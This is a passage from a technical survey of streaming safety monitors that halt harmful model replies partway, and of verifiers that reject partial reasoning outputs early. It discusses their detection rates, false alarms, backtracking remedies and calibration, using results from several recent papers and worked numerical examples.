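*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a checker, the Streaming Content Monitor. Most safety classifiers are trained on complete replies, which makes them unreliable on partial ones. This monitor was trained on FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts and replies with a label for every word. To make the labels, a language model judged whether each sentence was harmful, and a program then marked the nouns, verbs, adjectives and similar words in harmful sentences as harmful.

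The data support the view that harm comes and goes within a reply. In harmful replies to harmful prompts, 46% of sentences and 33% of words are labeled harmful, and these words occur about equally often at every point in the reply.

The monitor scores each token as the model writes it and stops the reply once it flags a set number of tokens as harmful. Its macro F1 score, an average over harmful and harmless replies, was above 0.95, about the same as for classifiers that read the entire reply. It reached its decisions after an average of 18% of the tokens, which would be about 75 words in a harmful reply of typical length for the dataset.

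Some of this speed may come from the prompt, which the monitor also reads. In FineHarm, two-thirds of the replies to harmful prompts are harmful, compared with fewer than 2% of the replies to harmless prompts. Giving each reply the same label as its prompt would be right 79% of the time.

The stopping rule never lowers its running total for harmless text, so false flags add up over a long reply. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in a thousand, independently, and stops after five flags. It would wrongly stop 0.4% of harmless replies with 1,000 tokens, but 56% of those with 5,000. A CUSUM rule would largely avoid this by subtracting a little for each token that looks harmless, so that old flags gradually stop counting.

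### Monitoring every sentence

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable judgement. Their monitor, a version of the small open model Qwen3-4B, checks the text after each sentence. It works one sentence behind the generating model. A buffer holds back each sentence until the monitor has approved it, so the reader waits a little at the start.

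StreamSafe, created to train the monitor, contains 62,000 complete and partial conversations with labels for eight kinds of harm. Harmful replies are cut most often near the sentence where the harm first appears, so that the monitor learns to recognise when a reply becomes harmful.

Across five benchmarks, SentGuard detected 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences and falsely flagged 7.41% of safe ones. A safe reply counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags it at any point, so the false alarm rate already includes the effect of repeated checks. The table compares SentGuard with Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream, a larger monitor that works token by token, on the four benchmarks from other sources.

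| Benchmark | SentGuard, caught within two sentences | SentGuard, false alarms | Qwen3Guard, caught within two sentences | Qwen3Guard, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 7.9% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 15.2% | 92.0% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 4.6% | 89.7% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 4.5% | 52.8% | 4.0% |

The false alarm rates range from 4.5% to 15.2% because nobody calibrated the monitor to keep them under a set limit. An operator who wanted a rate of at most 5% on each kind of conversation would need a stricter threshold for some kinds and would catch less harm in those.

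These measures, like the 18% for the Streaming Content Monitor, count from the start of the reply rather than from where the harm begins. An alarm after sentence two could therefore be a sentence late, if the harm began in sentence one, or early, if the harm would have begun in sentence five. On Safe-RLHF, SentGuard flagged 96% of harmful replies after only the first sentence, so that benchmark barely tests whether a monitor can detect a change. A measure suited to change detection would count the harmful sentences the model wrote before the alarm.

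### What to do after the alarm

The overseer can halt the reply, restart it, or go back to the last harmless point and continue from there. CUSUM estimates that point as the last step at which its sum was zero.

Suppose a twenty-sentence reply turns harmful in sentence fifteen and the alarm comes after sentence seventeen. A fresh attempt has a 20% chance of turning harmful in the same way. A continuation from sentence fourteen has a 60% chance, because the text already leads in that direction. If the monitor catches nine in ten harmful replies and the overseer repeats the same action after every alarm, the results are:

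| Action | Further sentences on average | Delivered replies that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | None, but the reply is incomplete |
| Start again | 24 | 2.4% |
| Go back to sentence fourteen | 10 | 13% |

Going back to an earlier point and resampling keeps more than half of the text, but it produces many more harmful continuations that the monitor could miss. It works best when the harm is a slip that a new continuation would probably not repeat, such as an insult in an otherwise polite reply. If the request itself is harmful, everything after the prompt may be leading towards the harm, so halting or starting again is safer.

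Models can also learn to withdraw their own text. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to write a special marker when a reply becomes unsafe. The system then discards everything before the marker, and the model begins a new reply. With Llama-3-8B, a small open model, 1.5% of replies were unsafe, compared with 6.1% for a similar model without this training, and its replies were no less helpful. The training also gave some protection against four kinds of attack that were not part of it.

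A full reset suits replies that go wrong at the start, but it discards the good parts of a long reply that has one bad sentence. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backtracking for Safety*, therefore trained models to return to an earlier point and rewrite only the faulty part, and reported much less toxic text with little extra computation. Value-filtered decoding goes back the shortest distance, replacing a single token before the reader or the model can build on it.

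All of these methods have to hold back some of the reply, as SentGuard does, so that the reader doesn't see text that is later withdrawn. A full reset may require holding back the whole reply, because the marker can come at any point. Also, if a model that monitors itself doesn't recognise a passage as harmful while writing it, it may not recognise it a sentence later either.

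## When early judgments are wrong

An overseer that rejects unfinished text relies on four assumptions:

- An output with a bad prefix rarely recovers.
- An output with a good prefix rarely fails later.
- Replacing a good output after a mistaken rejection costs little.
- New outputs resemble those in the calibration set.

Experiments published since early 2025 bear on all four. Most of them used mathematical problems and open models, many of them small.

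### Recovery from bad prefixes

A common way to measure recovery is to cut a failed output partway through and have the same model continue from the cut many times. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports such a test with QwQ-32B and smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers picked ten failed solutions per model, all to AIME 2024 problems that the model sometimes solved. They kept the first 15% of each solution and sampled 16 continuations of each. The success rate was nearly 20 percentage points lower than for fresh attempts at the same problems, a drop the paper calls the "prefix dominance trap".

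Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, on 131 problems from MATH-500. The model succeeded in 50.3% of fresh attempts, 38.3% of attempts continued from the first 30% of a failed solution, and 70.3% of attempts continued from the first 30% of a correct one.

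A 38.3% chance of success is high enough to justify finishing an attempt if doing so takes 70% of the tokens of a full one. Finishing then uses 0.7/0.383, or about 1.8 full attempts' worth of tokens per success, while starting again uses 1/0.503, or about 2.0. For the AIME result, restarting would use fewer tokens if fresh attempts succeeded half the time, because finishing would take 0.85/0.3, or about 2.8 attempts' worth per success, compared with 2.0 for a restart.

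### Why failed outputs understate recovery

These experiments start only from outputs that went on to fail, whereas an overseer sees every output with a given score, including those that will succeed. Suppose 100 prefixes get the same score, half with V = 0.7 and half with V = 0.1. On average, 40 of the outputs will succeed and 60 will fail, with 15 of the failures coming from prefixes with V = 0.7 and 45 from prefixes with V = 0.1. An experimenter who resamples only from the prefixes of failed outputs will therefore measure an average success rate of 25%, although the average across all prefixes with that score is 40%.

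The martingale property gives the size of this selection effect. For a problem with success rate V₀,

average V in outputs that will fail = V₀ − (variance of V)/(1 − V₀),

average V in outputs that will succeed = V₀ + (variance of V)/V₀.

So there is always a drop after failed prefixes if V varies at all, even in a model that is good at correcting itself. The gap between the two averages is the variance of V divided by V₀(1 − V₀), which is the share of the outcome that the text has already settled. In Kim and colleagues' data, the gap is 70.3 − 38.3 = 32 points, so the first 30% of the text settled about a third of the outcome. This is approximate because the position of the 30% mark isn't known until the solution ends. For an AIME problem with V₀ = 0.5, a 20-point drop would mean that the first 15% of the text had settled 40% of the outcome.

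### Thinking traps

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, define a trap as the earliest wrong assumption or unjustified leap that the later reasoning depends on. A judge model, GLM-4.7, found a trap in 89% of 484 failed solutions, ranging from 93% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct to 80% for GPT-OSS-120B. The high share is unsurprising, because the judge was given the correct answer and told to look for a decisive mistake.

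The resampling results are more informative. The researchers cut solutions at three kinds of position and measured how often new continuations reached the right answer:

| Model | Cut before the trap | Cut where the model later questioned its work | Cut at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

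Keeping the trap clearly raises the failure rate, even when the model later questions its own work. But the rate stays above 80% when the trap is removed. At least one of four models had failed each problem, so much of the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, and a fresh attempt might do little better.

Solutions with a trap in the first fifth of the text recovered 16% to 20% of the time, and those with a trap in the last fifth recovered 10% to 11% of the time. However, a solution takes fewer tokens to finish from a late trap. With a tenth of the text left and a 10% chance of success, finishing takes about as many tokens per success as one full attempt, which is far fewer than restarting would take on a problem this hard.

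In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (October 2026), Jeon, Cho and colleagues cut failed solutions by Qwen3-4B to AIME 2026 problems at ten equally spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the solutions they present, the success rate is high from early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low. This is consistent with a single decisive mistake, but the token limit may explain part of the drop. In their main experiments, the prefix and continuation together had to fit into 8,192 tokens, and Qwen3-4B's attempts at AIME 2024 averaged about 7,700, so a continuation from a late cut may have run out of tokens before it finished.

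### Helping an output recover

An overseer can cut the output back to an earlier point and change what the model reads next. Jeon and colleagues found that adding a word such as "wait" to the model's own text made little difference, but putting the same words in a new user message often changed how the model continued. Their method trains a small network to choose where to cut, then sends a message asking the model to solve the problem concisely. Across four models and six benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, it rose from 32.6% to 50.8%, and the corrections added 27% to the original token count.

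The gain disappeared for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with three times the token limit, so much of it probably came from getting the models to finish within the limit.

Another remedy is to share progress between parallel attempts. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, the model periodically summarizes each attempt in at most 256 tokens, and the system passes some of these summaries to the other attempts. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, this reduced the loss caused by a bad start from 19.9 points to 7.8. Total token use stayed about the same, but the attempts have to run side by side and are no longer independent. A wrong idea can spread between them, which makes a later majority vote less reliable.

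### Failures after a good start

Early text can also look fine in outputs that will fail. In *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of 500 mathematical problems and sampled 32 continuations from successive points in each. Continuing from the first four tokens, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct succeeded 85.7% of the time with correct solutions and 86.1% with incorrect ones, so those tokens did not show which solutions would fail. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate rose from 54.2% at the start to 96.2% after 512 tokens along correct solutions and fell substantially along incorrect ones.

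Ji and colleagues conclude that errors mostly occur in later steps, whereas Chen and colleagues found 44.4% of traps in the first fifth of the text. These findings are compatible because a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens in its first fifth, far more than the few tokens over which Ji's solutions were indistinguishable. More than half of the traps also come later, so an overseer that checked only once, at the end of the first fifth, would miss most of the failures that traps cause, even if it recognised every trap up to then.

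A partial solution that has led to a correct answer can still lead to a wrong one, even when most of the text is written. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut finished solutions at 75% of their length and had the model rewrite the rest once. They averaged the results over problems that the model had answered both correctly and incorrectly. When the original answer was correct, GPT-OSS-120B reached it again 95.5% of the time on AIME 2025, but only 66.0% of the time on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science questions.

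Later checks can catch failures that early ones miss, but a check at the three-quarter mark can save at most a quarter of an output's tokens, and each extra check uses part of the permitted false rejections. These drawbacks are acceptable if the operator mainly wants to stop bad answers from reaching a user. An operator who mainly wants to save computation may do better to accept some late failures and check only the finished answer.

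Rewriting the last quarter of a solution is a useful late check. Iwase and colleagues found that wrong answers reappeared after the rewrite less often than correct ones, across all five models and four benchmarks they tested. Giving reappearing answers more weight in a vote matched the accuracy of a large majority vote with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. The check adds about 25% to the length of each solution and requires a finished answer. When a wrong answer changes, the new one may also be wrong.

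### When the replacements go through the same verifier

If fresh attempts are independent, replacing a good output that was wrongly rejected takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the model's success rate. But the overseer judges each replacement with the same verifier that rejected the original. If that verifier gives low scores to a valid method, it will tend to reject the method every time.

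In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured the effect with Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They compared repeated sampling, which generates independent solutions, with verifier-guided beam search. They counted a problem as solved if at least one finished solution was correct.

On GSM8K with a process reward model, guided search led repeated sampling by over 20% when each method produced one solution. Repeated sampling was ahead by the time each had produced 16, and at 32 guided search trailed by about 5%. On the harder MATH problems, guided search trailed by nearly 30%. The comparison favored guided search, which used more computation per solution because it generated eight candidate steps for every one it kept.

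A simple model reproduces this pattern. Suppose an unguided attempt succeeds 10% of the time on any problem. On 80% of problems, the verifier works well and a guided attempt succeeds 60% of the time. On the other 20%, the verifier rejects every valid path.

| Attempts | Problems solved by repeated sampling | Problems solved by guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 48% |
| 4 | 34% | 78% |
| 16 | 81% | 80% |
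| 32 | 97% | 80% |

Guided search can never exceed 80%, because more attempts don't help on a problem where the verifier makes the same mistake every time.

Yu and colleagues traced the failed searches and found the same cause. In 77% to 89% of them, the search at some point had candidates that could still succeed and dropped them all. They counted a candidate as able to succeed if at least one of up to 16 continuations reached the right answer. A candidate with V = 0.05 would pass this lenient test more than half the time, so some of these rejections were reasonable. Guided search also fell further behind on harder problems. With DeepSeekMath 7B generating 32 solutions and a verifier estimating the chance of success, it trailed by 3.1% on the easiest MATH problems and by 23.9% on the hardest. The gap on the hardest problems was 32.8% when the training data left out that level.

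*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested more elaborate searches on 23 mathematical benchmarks, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its matching process reward model. Choosing the best of eight complete solutions averaged 72.7% accuracy. Beam search averaged 71.9%, and Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a step by completing solutions from it, averaged 71.2%. Neither differed significantly from best-of-eight, but both generated far more text.

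One of their methods used Weitzman's index to decide how many candidate next steps to sample. It reached 71.4%, significantly below best-of-eight. An optimal stopping rule finds high scores efficiently, but that helps little when the scores predict success poorly. Here the scores' correlation with correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier.

The remedy is to rely on the verifier less. Yu and colleagues had the search choose candidates at random, favoring those that scored higher. With DeepSeekMath 7B, this raised the rate at which a selection round kept a viable candidate by 1.6% to 11.8%, depending on the benchmark and the amount of randomness. They didn't test whether complete searches also improved.

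An operator can also exempt some attempts from early rejection. In the simple model, running 8 of the 32 attempts without the verifier would solve 57% of the problems on which the verifier fails, raising the share of all problems solved from 80% to 91%. The exempt attempts save no tokens, and someone must be able to recognise a right answer at the end.

### How wrong pruning compounds

A long search gives the verifier many chances to prune a valid path. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, define a false-prune rate, which is the share of still-solvable states at which a model gives up. If this rate is α at every check that a valid path reaches, the path survives m checks with probability

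(1 − α)^m.

With α at 1% per check, a valid path passes all 50 checks 61% of the time. Raising that to 95% requires lowering α to about 0.1%.

Having several valid paths offers some protection. If three paths each have a 61% chance of surviving and the errors are independent, at least one survives 94% of the time. But that chance stays near 61% if all three depend on a method that the verifier misjudges.

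Phua and colleagues observed this kind of compounding in a simpler task. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, had to check whether it had visited all k branches of a tree. Its accuracy fell roughly as rᵏ, where r is its accuracy for one branch. The researchers attribute a departure from this formula at 128 branches to correlated errors.

They also found that a model trained on complete search histories could make different decisions in the same state, depending on how it had reached that state. A false-prune rate measured in one kind of search may therefore not apply to another. Blocking the model's access to its earlier decisions solved this problem, but it requires an environment that writes out the full state at every step, and ordinary text does not include this.

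Models also reject their own lines of reasoning, and mistakes there do less damage. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B's reasoning on logic grids, arithmetic puzzles and planning tasks, where a program can check whether a line of reasoning could still succeed. When the model rejected a viable line for a false reason, the resulting detour typically took 37.5% of the solution's tokens. But solutions with such a rejection were about as likely to end correctly as others of the same length, because the model usually reached the answer by another path or by returning to the rejected line.

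An overseer can recover from wrongly rejecting a prefix if it stores rejected prefixes and returns to the best of them when newer attempts do badly. The backtracking sampler does something similar when it deletes text and later writes it again. Storing and revisiting prefixes takes memory and lengthens the search, and it helps only if the score sometimes ranks a wrongly rejected prefix above the alternatives.

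### Uneven errors across prompts

As with the easy and hard problems earlier, an average false rejection rate of 5% can hide a much higher rate on some prompts:

| Prompts | Good outputs | Wrongly rejected | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Unusual | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The operator sees an overall loss of 5% of good answers, as expected from calibration, but people with unusual prompts lose nearly a third of theirs. If unusual prompts later account for half of the good answers, the overall loss rises to 17%, even with the same model and verifier.

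The rewriting experiment is a real example of such a gap. If an overseer rejected every answer that changed when GPT-OSS-120B rewrote the last quarter, it would lose 4.5% of the correct answers on AIME 2025 and 34% of those on FrontierScience-Olympiad, according to figures from Iwase and colleagues. Within each benchmark, correct answers to harder problems also reappeared less often.

Calibrating each group separately corrects this for groups that the operator can identify in advance. With α and δ both at 5%, each group needs at least 59 good outputs. If the model succeeds on 10% of unusual prompts, collecting 59 good outputs for that group takes about 590 attempts.

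Lowering the threshold for unusual prompts also reduces the test's power to catch bad outputs. Suppose scores on these prompts are normally distributed, and bad outputs score one standard deviation lower than good ones. The shared threshold rejects 32% of the good outputs and 70% of the bad ones. A threshold that rejects only 5% of the good outputs rejects 26% of the bad ones. The operator may reasonably decide not to reject early on those prompts.

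### A different model or a new kind of task

Changing the model can alter what an early score means, even if the verifier stays the same. Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their small model on attempts that began with part of a failed solution. They compared it with the original model and with a version trained on fresh attempts at problems of medium difficulty. The last column shows the gap in results between continuing from a correct solution and continuing from a failed one, which is roughly the share of the outcome already settled.

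| Model | Fresh attempt | After 30% of a failed solution | After 30% of a correct solution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% | 32.0 points |
| Trained on medium problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% | 36.0 points |
| Trained on failed prefixes | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% | 18.6 points |

The model trained on failed prefixes recovers more often but benefits less from a good start. Its early text has much less effect on the outcome, so any early check can predict less. More of its good outputs contain a stretch that looks bad, so a threshold calibrated on the original model would probably reject too many of them.

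A verifier can be nearly useless on a new kind of task. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the process reward model that Schirmer and colleagues used on MATH, on their puzzles. They set its threshold so that it flagged as much text as their own method. It found 9% of the unsupported steps that human reviewers confirmed, and 9% of its flags were correct. Recalibrating the threshold on the puzzles would bring the false rejection rate back under its limit but could not restore the test's power.

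The operator therefore needs new finished outputs whenever the model, verifier, settings or type of prompt changes. Some trained components transfer better than thresholds do. When Jeon and colleagues took a network trained to choose cuts for one model and used it on another, accuracy rose by an average of 17.2 points, compared with 18.2 for a network trained on the second model's own solutions.

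### Mistakes that the model repairs

Reasoning models often make an error and then correct it later in the same output. An overseer that rejects an output at its first error will discard these outputs, however accurately it detects errors.

The counts that Chen and colleagues publish allow a rough estimate of how many correct solutions contain a wrong commitment, or trap, that the model later corrected. Of the 591 solutions to problems that three of the four models got right, at most 200 can be wrong. The judge found a trap in 313 of the 591, so at least 113 correct solutions contained one. That is at least 29% of the correct solutions in this group. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers removed 406 solutions from the whole dataset that reached the right answer although the judge thought the model had never escaped its trap.

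Their intervention experiment suggests that ignoring repairs lowers accuracy and uses more tokens. Their system predicts where the trap lies, cuts the solution just before it and has the model continue. On four benchmarks, GPT-OSS-20B scored 71.5% without intervention and 69.1% when the system cut at every trap it detected. When the system also predicted the chance of recovery and left alone any solution with at least a 60% chance, the score was 73.9%. Three of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so differences this small could be due to chance. Selective cutting used 39% extra tokens, compared with 49% for cutting at every detected trap. For GPT-OSS-120B, average accuracy over five benchmarks fell slightly even with selective cutting, from 80.6% to 79.2%.

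Visible changes of direction are also an unreliable sign of failure. Li and colleagues found that half of the steps flagged by words such as "alternatively" abandoned a line of reasoning that was a dead end. An overseer that penalised such words would discourage justified changes of direction as often as premature ones.

It is better to train a verifier to predict V, which already includes the chance that the model repairs an error. This training requires sampling many continuations per prefix, and Chen and colleagues sampled 36. Waiting a few steps after an apparent error is simpler and gives the model time to correct itself, but it uses more tokens.

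### Sparing some rejected outputs

An operator can measure wrong rejections by letting a small random share of rejected outputs finish, as in the sampling scheme for reinforcement learning.

Suppose the overseer handles 10,000 outputs and the verifier rejects 3,000. The system picks 5% of the rejected outputs at random, finishes those 150, and finds that 15 end well. This suggests that about 10% of the rejections, or 300 outputs, were mistakes. If 5,700 of the accepted outputs were good, the false rejection rate is 300/6,000 = 5%. With a sample of only 150, the 10% estimate has a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points, so the false rejection rate could be from about 3% to 7%.

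Finishing 5% of rejected outputs gives up about 5% of the tokens that rejection saves. The system has to choose these outputs at random. If it finished only borderline cases, the operator would learn nothing about good outputs with very low scores, which are the verifier's worst mistakes. Small groups of prompts need a higher sampling rate. If only 60 of the 3,000 rejections came from unusual prompts, a 5% sample would contain about three of them, too few to reveal a serious problem, so the system might have to finish all 60.

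When the overseer is checking for harmful text, the system has to finish the spared outputs where no user can see them. Someone then has to judge the results, which may cost more than generating the tokens.
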